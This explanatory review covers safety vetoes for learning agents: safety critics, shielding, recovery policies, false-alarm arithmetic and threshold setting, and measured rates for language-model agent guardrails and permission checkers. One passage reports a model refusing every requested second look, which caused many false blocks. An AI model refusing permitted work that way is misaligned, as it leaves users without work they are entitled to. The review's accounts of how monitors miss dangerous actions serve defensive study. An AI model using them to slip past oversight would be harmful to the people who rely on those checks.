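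Srinivasan and colleagues prove that the discounted probability of future failure stays at or below ε for every policy the agent uses while learning the new task. An accurate score for an action is, by definition, the discounted probability of failure if the agent takes that action and then follows the masked policy, so if the agent only takes actions that score at most ε, its risk can't exceed ε.

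The proof relies on four assumptions:

- The critic's scores are correct for every state and action the agent has experienced.
- The practice data covers every state and action the agent meets in the new task.
- Any action that can lead directly to failure does so with a probability above ε.
- Every state short of failure offers a safe action.

The third assumption rules out small, repeated risks. Suppose the robot has a chance *h* = 0.5% of falling at every step. With γ = 0.9, the critic's equation gives Q = γh / (1 − γ(1 − h)) ≈ 0.043. Every action passes a threshold of 0.05, yet the robot has a 92% chance of falling within 500 steps. The critic's score is correct here, but discounting gives later falls little weight.

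The fourth assumption is too weak for the proof, which requires an action that scores below the threshold ε in the starting state and in every state that follows. As written, the assumption requires only an action with some chance of avoiding failure on the next step. An action that saves the robot one time in a hundred would qualify, although its score would be far above ε.

Srinivasan and colleagues did not rely on these assumptions in their experiments, and failures still occurred. In a simple navigation task with a narrow bridge between two lava pits, the agent fell in about 1% of episodes. A simulated four-legged robot that had practised walking at 0.3 metres per second fell about 5% of the time while learning to walk at 0.4. Without the critic, it fell about three times as often. In a third task, which involved turning a cube in a robot hand, the masked agent dropped the cube least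 often of all the methods tested, but it was overcautious and performed worse than the unmasked agent.

The threshold ε also changed the navigation agent's route. The agent went the long way around the lava pits when ε was 0.05 and crossed the bridge when ε was 0.2.

If designers have an exact model of the environment, they can calculate the danger instead of learning it. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents software that computes the risk of every state and action in small grid worlds, then gives the agent a list of permitted actions at each step. On a slippery cliff, the risk threshold determines how far the agent must stay from the lava. This method avoids the errors of a learned critic, but few real environments have an exact model.

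### Overestimating risk on purpose

A critic is most likely to be wrong about actions that rarely appear in its data. *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* trains the critic to overestimate the danger of these actions. An extra training term raises the scores of actions the current policy would choose and lowers the scores of actions in the stored records. The two effects roughly cancel when the policy chooses what is in the records, but the score rises when it starts to favour something unfamiliar. If a vacuum cleaner that has always crept past the stairs started to favour speeding past them, speeding would get a high danger score, even with no recorded fall at that speed.

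The agent draws up to 100 candidate actions from its policy and takes the one with the lowest danger score. The paper proves that, with high probability, the chance of failure after each policy update is at most

χ + ζ − Δ/(1 − γ) + √(2δ) · γ · ε_C/(1 − γ)²

Here χ is the failure rate the designers will accept, and ζ is the error from estimating the current failure rate with a limited number of episodes. Δ is the critic's average overestimate, so more pessimism lowers the limit. The last term allows for the change in the policy, where δ caps the size of one update and ε_C is the largest average change in risk that the new policy causes in any state.

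With γ at 0.99 and both δ and ε_C at 0.01, that last term is about 14, while a probability can't exceed 1. The critic would need to overestimate risk by about 0.14 on average to cancel it. Designers can't directly check whether it does, because they would need to know the true risk. The formula shows why small updates and pessimism help, but it doesn't give a dependable failure rate for a particular robot.

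The experimental results are more useful. They cover five simulated tasks, including driving around traps, pushing a block without toppling it and walking on four legs. The method reduced failures by up to 50% compared with earlier safe exploration methods, with similar or better task rewards. A stricter limit led to fewer failures but slower learning. Even with χ set to zero, the agent failed quite a few times early in training, when the critic was still inaccurate. Some failures are unavoidable with this approach, because the critic learns what failure is only from examples of it.

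### Switching to a recovery policy

Avoiding danger may take several coordinated steps, so replacing a single action may not be enough. *Recovery RL* therefore hands control to its recovery policy, whose only objective is to lower the critic's danger score. The task policy regains control once its proposed actions score low enough again.

Both the critic and the recovery policy start learning before the task begins, from records that include deliberate failures. For the block-lifting task, these records contained 20,000 steps, 363 of which showed a toppled block. The method worked well with only 1,000 steps but did much worse with no early training.

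The researchers compared methods by dividing the number of successes by the number of safety violations. In six simulated tasks, their method's ratio was 2 to 20 times better than the next best method's. On a real surgical robot steering around obstacles, it was three times better. The other methods often completed a similar number of tasks but had many more violations.

The recovery policy often took over and still failed to prevent the violation. It was already in control in 95% to 98% of violations in the block-lifting task and 83% to 86% in a maze. The critic had given a warning in these cases, but it came too late or the recovery policy couldn't use it, so a better recovery policy would help. On the real robot, the recovery policy was not active in any of the violations. The critic had missed the danger, so a better recovery policy would not help there.

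A separate recovery policy isn't always better than changing the reward. In *Safety Optimized Reinforcement Learning via Multi-Objective Policy Optimization*, Honari, Ghafarian Tamizi and Najjaran (2024) used a safety critic to shrink positive rewards for risky actions without blocking any. In seven simulated robot tasks, their method generally had fewer violations than action masking and recovery switching, with similar or higher rewards. But they turned off early training for every method, and the recovery method depends heavily on it. The result is most relevant to designers who have no records of past failures.

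### Keeping a verified way back

A system can avoid relying on a learned recovery policy by approving an action only after confirming that a trusted backup controller could still bring the agent to safety. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (Goodall, 2026) does this for agents whose environment is partly unknown. The designers must supply a simple backup controller and a region in which it can keep the agent safe forever. For the vacuum cleaner, this region might be a rug in the middle of the room.

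Before each action, the system predicts where the robot would be at each step if it took that action and then let the backup controller drive for a fixed number of steps. The predictions come from Gaussian processes, statistical models that also estimate uncertainty, so each prediction is a region of likely positions that is larger where data is scarce. The system approves the action only if every region stays clear of the stairs and the last one lies entirely on the rug. Otherwise, the backup controller acts immediately.

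This solves the problem of finding an action that passes, because each approved action leaves a route back that the system has already checked. If the robot's next proposal fails the test, the backup controller can follow that route. The robot must start on the rug so that a safe route exists from the beginning.

The chance of a violation over a run is at most the sum of the risks allowed at each step. For a simulated one-legged hopping robot, Goodall allowed a risk of 0.0001 per step for 1,000 steps, which guarantees at least a 90% chance of a safe run. This guarantee holds only if the Gaussian processes estimate their uncertainty correctly, the environment responds smoothly to actions, and the likely positions follow an approximately bell-shaped distribution.

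At the end of training, the system broke no safety rules in any of the ten test tasks. In seven of them, it also earned the highest reward of the methods that never broke the rules. It did break them early in training, before its models had enough data. Safety could also reduce reward a lot. In one obstacle course, the shielded agent earned 22.9, while an agent trained with an automatically adjusted penalty earned 34.2 but broke the safety rule every time.

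The hopping robot's perfect safety record is misleading because the backup controller intervened at every step, so the learned policy never controlled the robot. The robot earned the full reward for staying upright only because the backup controller kept it up. Goodall attributes the constant intervention to the difficulty of finding a large enough safe region for a complex robot.

Designers with a detailed mathematical model can prove in advance that a backup action always exists. *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (2025) uses the example of a train, for which braking with maximum force always passes the check. Designers have no such proof for a learned critic, because it can give every available action a high danger score.

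### When no action passes

A veto system needs a plan for when every action fails the check. This can happen because the agent is in an irrecoverable state, but also because of a false alarm or a threshold that is too strict. If the vacuum cleaner is on a harmless landing where every action scores between 0.2 and 0.3, a threshold of 0.05 blocks every action, and the scores alone aren't enough to determine whether the danger is real.

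| Response | What it requires | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Take the least dangerous action | Only the danger scores | May carry out an action with a very high score |
| Use a recovery policy | A second policy that works from this state | May start too late or steer badly |
| Stop | A state in which stopping is safe | Leaves the task unfinished and may cause harm itself |
| Ask a person | Enough time and an attentive person | The person may approve a dangerous action |
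| Revise the plan | An agent that can find a different approach | The new plan may have the same flaw |

The simplest response is to take the least dangerous action. Srinivasan and colleagues do this, and their robots usually steadied themselves, which prevented a fall but limited the reward they could earn for the rest of the episode. Saunders and colleagues built the same rule into action pruning, which never blocks the action with the lowest danger score. This keeps the game going, but the veto can't stop a catastrophe if every action leads to one.

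The veto can also reject every action during normal training. In *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration*, the threshold for each action is (1 − γ) times the gap between the acceptable failure rate and the latest measured one. With γ at 0.99, an acceptable rate of 3% and a measured rate of 5%, the threshold is −0.0002. A probability can't be negative, so no correctly scored action can pass. The agent then takes the lowest-scoring action it can find until its failure rate improves.

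Designers can also combine several responses. *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* (Zhong, Liu and Wang, 2026) describes a robot that first makes a safe stop. If necessary, it then reverses to the last position from which some action was permitted, looks for a wider range of shorter plans, and finally asks a person to take control. The paper recommends reporting how often the robot uses these fallbacks as well as how often it collides, since a robot that constantly stops may be safe but useless.

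The system also limits what the learned predictor can do. A fixed check, based on measurements such as the robot's size and braking distance, decides which actions are allowed. The learned danger scores only help choose among them. This precaution is sensible because the predictor still missed 14% of collisions in simulation. But the fixed check covers only the hazards its designers included, so it offers no protection from an obstacle the sensors can't detect.

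### Block, confirm or revise

Software agents often have more options than robots mid-movement. A language-model agent about to delete a folder can usually wait while a person checks the request, or it can propose deleting a single file instead. *NEXUS* (Hossain, Nipu and colleagues, 2026) therefore goes beyond allowing or blocking an action and can also ask the user to confirm it or send the plan back for revision.

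NEXUS checks the agent's whole plan before any of it runs. Nine written rules look for problems such as missing permissions and irreversible actions, and a separate check looks for passwords and sensitive files. A small statistical model also gives the plan a risk score between 0 and 1, based on features such as its length and whether it includes any irreversible steps. The system then applies these instructions in order:

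1. Block the plan if it has two or more critical problems.
2. If it has one critical problem, block it at a risk score of 0.75 or more, and otherwise ask the user.
3. Ask the user if there is a high-severity problem.
4. Request a revision if there is a medium-severity problem.
5. Ask the user if the risk score is at least 0.70, even if no rule has found a problem.
6. Allow everything else.

The learned score can't block a plan by itself. It mainly determines whether the system firmly refuses a plan with one critical problem or asks the user about it. In a test on 128 artificial plans, adding the score did not change which plans the system flagged as unsafe, but it raised the share of plans that received the right response from 36.7% to 64.1%. The entire improvement came from 35 plans that the system had previously sent to the user and now correctly blocked.

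A harder test used 200 plans that the researchers wrote without following the wording of the rules. The results were as follows.

| Correct response | Allowed | Blocked | Sent to user | Sent for revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allow (35 plans) | 19 | 3 | 13 | 0 |
| Block (71 plans) | 6 | 30 | 35 | 0 |
| Ask the user (54 plans) | 2 | 4 | 48 | 0 |
| Revise (40 plans) | 15 | 0 | 25 | 0 |

When NEXUS was uncertain, it usually asked the user for approval. This made false alarms less disruptive, since 13 of the 16 safe plans it stopped could still go ahead if the user approved them. But it also sent the user nearly half of the plans it should have blocked. Whether those plans are stopped then depends on the user's attention, and the testers in Anthropic's study caught fewer than one in seven dangerous commands. NEXUS never sent a plan back for revision in this test, because its rules for medium-severity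 problems did not match any of the 40 plans that needed revision. It allowed 15 of those plans to run unchanged.

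## Why are most alarms false when catastrophes are rare?

When catastrophes are rare, most alarms are false because harmless actions far outnumber dangerous ones. If one action in a thousand is dangerous, a predictor that wrongly flags 1% of harmless actions raises about ten false alarms for every true one.

### The share of alarms that are true

Three numbers determine how many alarms are true. The base rate *b* is the share of all cases that are dangerous, the detection rate *d* is the share of dangerous cases that set off an alarm, and the false-alarm rate *f* is the share of harmless cases that do. Out of all cases, a share d·b are dangerous and flagged, and a share f·(1 − b) are harmless and flagged. Bayes' rule then gives

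share of alarms that are true = d·b / (d·b + f·(1 − b))

The detection rate, false alarm rate and base rate must all use the same unit. Dhodapkar and Pishori report that their SafetyDrift monitor detected 94.7% of violations with 11.8% false alarms. These rates are per run, meaning one whole task from start to finish. In 72 test runs, the monitor flagged 36 of the 38 that ended in a violation and 4 of the 34 that didn't. The base rate must therefore also be a share of runs. It is usually higher than the share of actions that are dangerous, because each run contains many actions. If one action in a thousand is dangerous, independently of the others, about 3% of 30-action runs contain a dangerous action.

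The table applies SafetyDrift's rates to 10,000 runs.

| Share of runs that are dangerous | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 4,735 | 590 | 89% |
| 1 in 10 | 947 | 1,062 | 47% |
| 1 in 100 | 95 | 1,168 | 7.5% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9 | 1,179 | 0.8% |

The monitor is equally good in every row. An alarm multiplies the odds of danger by d/f, which is about 8 here, so odds of 1 to 99 rise only to 8 to 99. For half of all alarms to be true, the false-alarm rate has to be about as low as the base rate.

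These figures are rough because there were so few test runs. The 95% confidence interval for the false-alarm rate is 5% to 27%, so if one run in a hundred is dangerous, the share of alarms that are true could be from about 3% to 16%.

The rates may also depend on the mix of tasks. Across all 357 runs, agents committed violations in all 100 communication runs and 80 of the 100 data-handling runs, but in only 6 of the 157 system-administration and debugging runs. Dhodapkar and Pishori set aside a fifth of the runs for testing, in the same proportions, so about 36 dangerous and 4 safe test runs came from communication and data handling. A monitor that flagged all runs of those two types and no others would catch 36 of the 38 violations and raise false alarms on 4 of the 34 safe runs, which is exactly SafetyDrift's score. The match could be a coincidence, but it means the 11.8% false-alarm rate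 may be a poor guide for a company whose agents only debug code.

### How false alarms add up over a task

A rate that looks small for one action can be large for a whole task. Chen, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *SAFEPRED*, tested four guardrails, which are separate checks on an agent's proposed actions. Their own system, SafePred, wrongly flagged 4.5% of safe actions. If errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in *n* safe actions is

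1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

When *f* is 4.5% and *n* is 30, this is about 75%. The best of the four guardrails, with an *f* of 2.5%, would still interrupt 53% of such tasks, and the worst, with an *f* of 6.2%, would interrupt 85%.

Errors are rarely independent, though. A guardrail that misreads one bank transfer will probably misread the next. Dependence changes how false alarms are spread across tasks, but not their average number, which is 30 × 0.045 = 1.35 per task. In the extreme case, a guardrail falsely flags all 30 actions in 4.5% of tasks and none in the rest. In a milder case, a third of tasks have a false-alarm rate of 13.5% per action and the others have none, so about 33% of tasks have at least one false alarm.

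When false alarms cluster, most users see fewer of them, but a few users see many more. Clustering also weakens rules that count alarms, such as Claude Code's limit of three blocked actions in a row. If false alarms were independent, the odds of three in a row would be about one in 16 million at the 0.4% false-alarm rate that Anthropic measured. But an agent whose harmless action has just been blocked often tries something similar, and the classifier may well block that for the same reason.

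At a 0.4% false-alarm rate, a session with 30 checked actions has an 11% chance of at least one false alarm if errors are independent. The payroll company Gusto, one of Anthropic's customers, found that about 10% of its sessions included a block. This is close to the 11% estimate, but it doesn't confirm the 0.4% rate because it includes correct blocks and sessions vary in length.

### Scores from half-and-half training

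The half-and-half batches that Lipton and colleagues use make the score overstate the risk. To correct it, designers can use odds, meaning the probability of danger divided by the probability of safety. If *s* is the score and *b* is the real base rate, then

true odds = s/(1 − s) × b/(1 − b)

Suppose one state in a thousand is dangerous and the robot vacuum cleaner's predictor gives a state a score of 0.9. The score alone implies odds of 9 to 1. Multiplying by the real odds of danger, 1 to 999, gives 9/999, or a probability of about 0.9%. A score of 0.5 means that the state is exactly as dangerous as the average state, and only a score of 0.999 means an even chance of catastrophe. (If the batches have some other mix, designers must also divide by the odds of danger in the batches.)

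The correction never changes which of two states has the higher score, so a veto needs only a different threshold. For the same reason, the correction doesn't help the predictor tell danger from safety.

The correction matters more when the score is used as a penalty. The raw score overstates the risk by a factor of 2 when the score is 0.999, about 100 when it is 0.9 and about 900 when it is 0.1, so the overstatement is largest for the safest states. Lowering the penalty strength λ can't fix this, since it shrinks all the penalties by the same factor.

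The correction requires a good estimate of the base rate, which changes during training. As the robot learns to avoid the stairs, danger becomes rarer, but the batches remain half dangerous and half safe, so the actual probability of danger at a given raw score keeps falling.

### Dangerous labels on harmless steps

Labelling the last *k* states before a catastrophe as dangerous also inflates the danger scores of harmless places. Suppose *k* is 20 and the robot makes a wrong turn five steps before it falls. In the first 15 of the 20 states labelled dangerous, it was driving across ordinary floor.

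If this is typical, ordinary floor makes up 75% of the danger examples and almost 100% of the safe ones. A network trained on equal numbers of each will give ordinary floor a score of 0.75/(0.75 + 1), or about 0.43. With λ at 0.5, the robot loses about 0.21 units of reward for every step across a harmless room.

The odds correction removes most of this error. If the robot falls once every 20,000 steps, one state in a thousand has a danger label, and the corrected score for ordinary floor is 0.00075. The score is accurate as a forecast, because about 15 of every 20,000 steps on ordinary floor came shortly before a fall. But the floor did not cause those falls, and avoiding it would not have been the right way to prevent them.

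More data of the same kind doesn't solve the problem. Lipton and colleagues prove that the reward lost through errors in the fear model shrinks towards zero as the number of training examples grows. The proof relies on an error bound for cases where some classifier could label every example correctly, but none can here because identical patches of floor have both labels.

Labels for language-model agents also contain errors. Dhodapkar and Pishori labelled most steps with fixed rules about which tools the agent used and how sensitive the files were. These rules can detect that an agent sent an email after opening a confidential file, but not whether it removed the confidential parts first. Some recorded violations may therefore have been harmless, and some of the monitor's alarms that were counted as true may have been false.

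### Setting the threshold from the costs

If designers can put a cost on each kind of error, they can calculate the best threshold. Let *p* be the corrected probability that an action leads to catastrophe, A the cost of a false alarm and M the cost of a miss. Blocking the action has an expected cost of (1 − p)·A, because it wastes a harmless action with probability 1 − p. Allowing it has an expected cost of p·M. Blocking is cheaper when p·M is greater than (1 − p)·A, which happens when *p* is above

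p* = A / (A + M)

If a block always prevents the harm, a correct block has no downside, and a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the system should block any action with more than a 1% chance of catastrophe. That probability must be corrected for the real base rate. When one action in a thousand is catastrophic, a predictor trained on equal numbers of safe and catastrophic actions gives an action with a 1% risk a raw score of about 0.91. A designer who set the threshold at a raw score of 0.01 would block actions with a real risk of only about one in 100,000.

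If the assumed cost of a miss is very large, the system blocks nearly everything. Suppose a fall means a €400 repair and a false alarm leaves ten cents' worth of floor uncleaned. The threshold is then 0.1/400.1, or 0.00025. Ordinary floor has a corrected score of 0.00075, which is above the threshold, so the robot can't move at all. The threshold drops to about one in a million if a miss costs a million times as much as a false alarm, and to zero if the cost is infinite. A few thousand training episodes aren't enough to establish that any action is that safe.

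Some of the false alarms come from the formula, which treats every action as the last chance to prevent the catastrophe. A robot 15 steps from the stairs can safely take one more step and stop later. The relevant risk is the chance that this step makes the fall unavoidable, which is close to zero on ordinary floor. If the system instead uses the chance of an eventual fall under the current policy, it counts the same fall against each of the 20 steps before it.

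The same reasoning applies to the second stage of Anthropic's classifier, which cut the false-alarm rate by 8.1 percentage points but raised the miss rate by 10.4. If one action in a thousand is dangerous, the extra stage is worthwhile as long as a miss is less than about 780 times as harmful as a false alarm. If one in ten thousand is dangerous, the limit is about 7,800 times. In Claude Code, a false alarm usually leads to a single retry, while a miss might delete a company's production database, so a miss could easily be harmful enough to exceed the limit. Anthropic recommends careful human review for high-stakes infrastructure.

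### Conformal calibration

Putting a cost on a catastrophe is often hard. Conformal calibration lets designers choose an acceptable miss rate instead. They need *n* examples of real danger that they did not use in training, and they set the threshold as follows:

1. Score all *n* examples and sort the scores from lowest to highest.
2. Choose the highest acceptable miss rate, α.
3. Calculate α(n + 1) and round down to a whole number, *m*.
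4. Use the *m*-th lowest score as the threshold, and block every action that scores at least that much.

If the next dangerous case comes from the same source as the *n* examples, its score is equally likely to take any place in the combined ranking of n + 1 scores. The system misses the case only if its score is among the lowest *m*, and the chance of that is at most m/(n + 1), which is no more than α. This guarantee holds even if the predictor is poorly trained and its scores are badly calibrated.

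For example, with Anthropic's 52 dangerous actions and α at 5%, 0.05 × 53 is 2.65, so *m* is 2 and the second-lowest score becomes the threshold. With α at 1%, *m* is 0, and the only way to guarantee that miss rate is to block everything. A 1% guarantee requires at least 99 examples of real danger, which may be hard to find when catastrophes are rare.

The method places no limit on false alarms. The threshold depends on the lowest-scoring dangerous examples, and many harmless actions may score just as high. If the second-lowest dangerous score is 0.03 and 40% of harmless actions score at least that much, the system will block all of those harmless actions. If one action in a thousand is dangerous and the system misses 5% of those, only about one alarm in 400 would be true.

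Designers can instead calibrate on harmless examples, which are plentiful, to limit the false-alarm rate. The miss rate then has no limit.

The guarantee is also an average over all dangerous cases. A system could meet it by catching every attempt to delete files while missing every attempt to leak passwords, if leaks are rare enough among those cases. Because actions within a run resemble one another, designers who want a guarantee for whole runs should calibrate on one number per run, such as the highest score before the catastrophe. If the agent later causes new kinds of danger, the guarantee no longer holds.

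### Measured false-alarm rates

Published false-alarm rates for agent guardrails range from under 1% to over 50%, largely because researchers count different things on different tasks. Besides the tests described above, two studies from late 2026 are especially useful. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues, 2026) applied safety rules to recorded runs from AgentDojo, a set of office, banking and travel tasks for testing whether planted instructions can hijack an agent. *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested the built-in permission checkers of the coding agents Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Qwen Code.

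| Source | Guardrail | Harmless cases | Counted per | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | Web tasks | Action | 2.5% |
| | SafePred | Web tasks | Action | 4.5% |
| | HarmonyGuard | Web tasks | Action | 5.2% |
| | GuardAgent | Web tasks | Action | 6.2% |
| Anthropic | Claude Code | Employees' real work | Action | 0.4% |
| Yang and colleagues | Claude Code, Codex, Qwen Code | AgentDojo | Action | 12%, 0.7%, 13% |
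| | Claude Code, Codex, Qwen Code | Vague operations tasks | Action | 37%, 10%, 31% |
| Dhodapkar and Pishori | SafetyDrift | Simulated office and technical tasks | Run | 11.8% |
| | Language model judging each step alone | Same runs | Run | 38.2% |
| | Keyword filter | Same runs | Run | 55.9% |
| Kekatos and colleagues | Five general rules | AgentDojo | Run | 29.3% |

False-alarm rates per run can't be compared directly with rates per action. A guardrail that wrongly flags 1.15% of actions would flag about 29% of 30-action runs if its errors were independent, so the guardrail with the 29.3% rate in the last row could make fewer errors per action than SafePred.

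Chen and colleagues' four rates are comparable because all four guardrails judged the same recorded actions. But dangerous actions were common in those recordings. GuardAgent labelled 21.1% of all actions wrongly, and false alarms can account for at most 6.2 percentage points of that. The rest must be misses, so at least 16% of the actions were dangerous. If only one action in a thousand were dangerous, about 98% of SafePred's alarms would be false, even if it caught every dangerous action.

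The 29.3% false-alarm rate comes from fixed rules, not a trained predictor. The rules flagged 36 of 123 harmless runs (95% confidence interval 22% to 38%). Each rule requires some kind of approval before a risky action, such as transferring money. AgentDojo's recordings contain no approvals, so the rules flagged every action of a risky type. They flagged 79% of harmless banking runs but only 11% of harmless travel runs, the kind of clustering described above. They caught only 70% of successful attacks, and Kekatos and colleagues consider them suitable for choosing runs for human review but not for blocking.

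A rule that checks for danger more directly can avoid such false alarms. Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, studied agents that act on a database record after someone else has changed it. One check blocked the action if anything in the system had changed, which blocked 100% of the actions that were still safe. A second check looked only for changes to the record itself and blocked 80% of the safe actions. A third tested whether the conditions that made the action safe still held, such as a valid approval, and it blocked no safe actions. It also blocked every unsafe action of the kinds its conditions covered, but it missed all five kinds of danger that the researchers had left out of those conditions.

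The biggest difference in the table is between Anthropic's 0.4% for Claude Code and the 37% that Yang and colleagues found. The tests used different versions of the classifier, but the difference in tasks probably matters more. Anthropic used 10,000 actions from its employees' ordinary work, while Yang and colleagues used 128 operations tasks with deliberately vague requests, such as a request to delete old files that doesn't say whose. *SteerBench-Work* (2026), a set of tests for such checkers, points out that blocking a "safe" action may be reasonable when permission is this unclear.

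On the vague tasks, a block gave almost no information about whether an action was authorized. Claude Code's checker blocked 46% of unauthorized actions and 37% of authorized ones, so a block multiplied the odds that an action was unauthorized by only about 1.25. Codex and Qwen Code blocked authorized actions slightly more often than unauthorized ones, though none of these differences was statistically significant.

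When Yang and colleagues put the more capable Claude Opus 5.5 in charge of Claude Code's checks, misses fell from 10 of 24 unauthorized actions to 1, but false alarms on the AgentDojo tasks rose from 23 to 134 of 224 authorized actions. The model had refused every request for a detailed second look, and Claude Code treats a refusal as a block.

Clearer instructions helped much more. Yang and colleagues added one sentence to each request stating which objects the agent was allowed to change. False alarms on the vague tasks fell to 2% or 3% for all three products, and misses fell from 67–92% to 8–26%. The added sentences came from the benchmark's answer key, so they were always complete and correct. Users' own instructions would probably help less. Still, most of the checkers' errors came from missing information about what the user wanted. Of the 143 unauthorized actions, 132 broke a rule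 that appeared nowhere in the request or in anything the agent had read.

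## What is lost when a necessary action is blocked?

Blocking an action that an agent needed to take leaves the task undone and keeps the agent from learning what the action would have led to. Doing nothing may also hurt someone. The threshold formula A/(A + M) can count the first two losses in the penalty for a false alarm, but it leaves out harm from inaction because it is based on the assumption that a block never causes harm.

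### Work left undone

Suppose an agent reads that a snapshot, a saved copy of some data, has passed validation, and prepares to put it into use. Just before it does, another program changes the snapshot's record. The change could be a routine audit note, which leaves the snapshot fit for use, or a failed validation, which means it isn't. Both changes raise the record's version number, so a check based only on that number blocks the agent either way.

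Zheng and colleagues built pairs of cases like this for sixteen operations on a working database, including deleting files and granting access. They measured how much work got done safely, as well as the false alarms described above. In a scripted test, they timed the other program's change to land just before the agent's own. In a second test, sixteen programs kept changing records at random moments, and 70% of their changes were harmless.

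| The check blocks the agent if | Safe completions, scripted test | Safe completions, busy database |
|---|---|---|
| Anything in the system has changed | 29.0% | 3.5% |
| The record has changed | 38.1% | 33.5% |
| The conditions for safety no longer hold | 74.4% | 77.8% |

All three checks prevented every unsafe change in these tests, so the extra blocking by the two cruder checks added no safety. On a busy database, the crudest check stopped almost all work.

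The cruder checks did better against hazards that the designers had forgotten. They stopped three of the five that the precise check missed, including an approval that expired after the agent had read it. They missed the other two because both were changes elsewhere in the database that did not alter the record or the system-wide counter.

Designers can sometimes add a forgotten condition without blocking more harmless work. One of the five hazards was deleting a file that another job had just started to use. After a check for such jobs was added, the agent still deleted the file in all 100 trials in which a job registered its use of the file while the deletion was under way. Zheng and colleagues then used a lock on the file's record to make the job and the deletion take turns. This stopped every unsafe deletion, allowed all 100 harmless ones, and added about a fifth of a millisecond to the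 typical deletion.

A block also does less harm if the agent knows what to do next. Zheng and colleagues tested four small language models on blocked actions that were never safe to retry. When the models were told only that the version had changed, and could consult a possibly outdated copy of the data, they retried 48.2% of the time. Supplying the current data cut this to 26.6%. Telling them that a safety condition had failed, along with supplying the current data, cut it to 5.2%, and naming the condition cut it to 1.6%. The experiment did not measure whether the models found a good action to take instead.

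### What the agent never finds out

A blocked action has no outcome to learn from. If a robot vacuum cleaner never crosses a landing that its predictor wrongly marks as dangerous, it collects no data on safe crossings that could correct the predictor. A strict veto prevents every crossing, whereas a penalty may still allow occasional ones.

Correcting the predictor can take a lot of evidence. To show with 95% confidence that the risk of a fall is below 1% per crossing, the robot would need to cross about 300 times without falling, since 0.99³⁰⁰ is about 0.05. The veto blocks every crossing, so the robot can't collect this evidence.

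If the robot asks its owner for confirmation instead of blocking a crossing outright, each approved crossing adds an outcome to the log that a block would have prevented. These outcomes are a biased sample because people tend to approve what already looks safe to them. Evidence therefore remains scarce for crossings that the owner and the predictor both wrongly rate as dangerous. A simulator can supply some of the missing outcomes if it models those crossings accurately.

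Blocking an action can also keep an agent from learning how people would respond. A robot that always keeps clear of crowds, for example, never learns that people will step aside for it.

### The freezing robot problem

In *Unfreezing the robot*, Trautman and Krause (2010) studied robots that have to move through crowds. They describe the "freezing robot" problem, in which the surroundings become so complex that an ordinary planner classifies every way forward as unsafe and the robot stops moving.

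One cause is uncertainty about where people will go. If a planner's estimate of someone's walking speed could be off by half a metre per second, its estimate of their position could be off by half a metre after one second and 2.5 metres after five. With errors that large, a few people are enough to make a collision seem possible anywhere in a corridor.

Better predictions help only up to a point, as Trautman (2013), in *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds*, explains. Suppose the planner knows exactly where each of *n* people will walk. It then looks for the robot path with the lowest cost

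J(robot's path) = c(robot's path, path 1, …, path *n*)

where *c* adds up the length of the robot's path and the penalties for collisions. The people's paths are fixed, so each extra person takes up more of the same floor. The lowest available cost rises as the crowd grows, until even the best path is a bad one. A group walking shoulder to shoulder towards the robot can cause this without a dense crowd. The planner finds no gap between them, although they would have made one.

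The mistake is to assume that people will walk the same way whatever the robot does. Trautman's planner instead predicts the paths of the robot and the people together. It starts with a separate prediction for each and multiplies these by a factor that depends on the distance *d* between them:

ψ(d) = 1 − α · exp(−d²/2h²)

With α close to 1, the factor is small when two agents would be very close and approaches 1 when they are far apart, and *h* sets the distance over which the effect fades. This favours combinations of paths in which everyone makes a little room. Trautman rejected the simpler assumption that people always give way because it would make the robot aggressive and possibly dangerous. If someone doesn't give way, new observations outweigh the planner's assumption of cooperation, and the robot goes around that person.

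Trautman tested the planners at lunchtime in a cafeteria at the California Institute of Technology, where a robot had to travel six metres through the crowd. He followed the robot, stopped it whenever a collision seemed imminent, and counted those runs as unsafe. The planner that ignored cooperation was unsafe in 63% of 126 runs. The basic cooperative planner was unsafe in 28% of 89 runs, and a version that also modelled where people were heading was unsafe in 19% of 108.

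The difference between 63% and 19% is partly because more of the runs by the planner that ignored cooperation took place in dense crowds. Based on its results at each density, the best planner would have been unsafe in about 32% of runs if it had faced the same mix of crowds, which is still about half the other planner's rate. Trautman also decided what counted as unsafe.

Another planner in the study worked much like a veto. It considered several speeds up to 0.3 metres per second, rejected any with a collision probability above 0.3, and chose the fastest that remained. In dense crowds it rejected almost every speed, so the robot barely moved until the crowd thinned. The robot never completed a run at an average density above 0.55 people per square metre, about half as dense as a shoulder-to-shoulder crowd.

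These results show that avoiding people can be more dangerous than moving among them. The planner that ignored cooperation often sent the robot creeping along a wall, where it couldn't steer precisely enough to avoid hitting things. Trautman also noticed that people couldn't tell whether a stationary robot was off or waiting for them, but the results don't show that a stationary robot endangered anyone.

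### Stopping, or failing to stop, in traffic

Stopping on a road can be dangerous. Roboticists call a robot passively safe if it is at rest whenever a collision happens. A stricter standard, passive friendly safety, also requires the robot not to stop where others can't avoid hitting it. A car that stops in the middle of an intersection may be passively safe but fail the stricter standard.

On December 20, 2025, a power cut in San Francisco turned off traffic lights across the city. Many of Waymo's driverless taxis stopped and blocked streets (Fortune, 2025). Some stopped in the middle of intersections, and other cars had to swerve around them. Waymo temporarily suspended its service.

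Waymo's software normally treats a dark traffic light as a four-way stop. But according to Bloomberg Law's *Waymo to Update Software Across Fleet After Major Power Failure* (2025), the company said a car will sometimes "request a confirmation check" before it proceeds. Waymo also said its cars successfully handled 7,000 dark signals on the day of the power failure, and it promised a software update.

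Asking a person for confirmation works best when requests are rare and arrive one at a time. A blackout can cause many robotaxis to need help at once and also cut them off from that help. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reported that a power cut knocked out mobile phone networks as well as traffic lights, and warned that an earthquake, flood or fire could leave hundreds of stopped robotaxis in the way.

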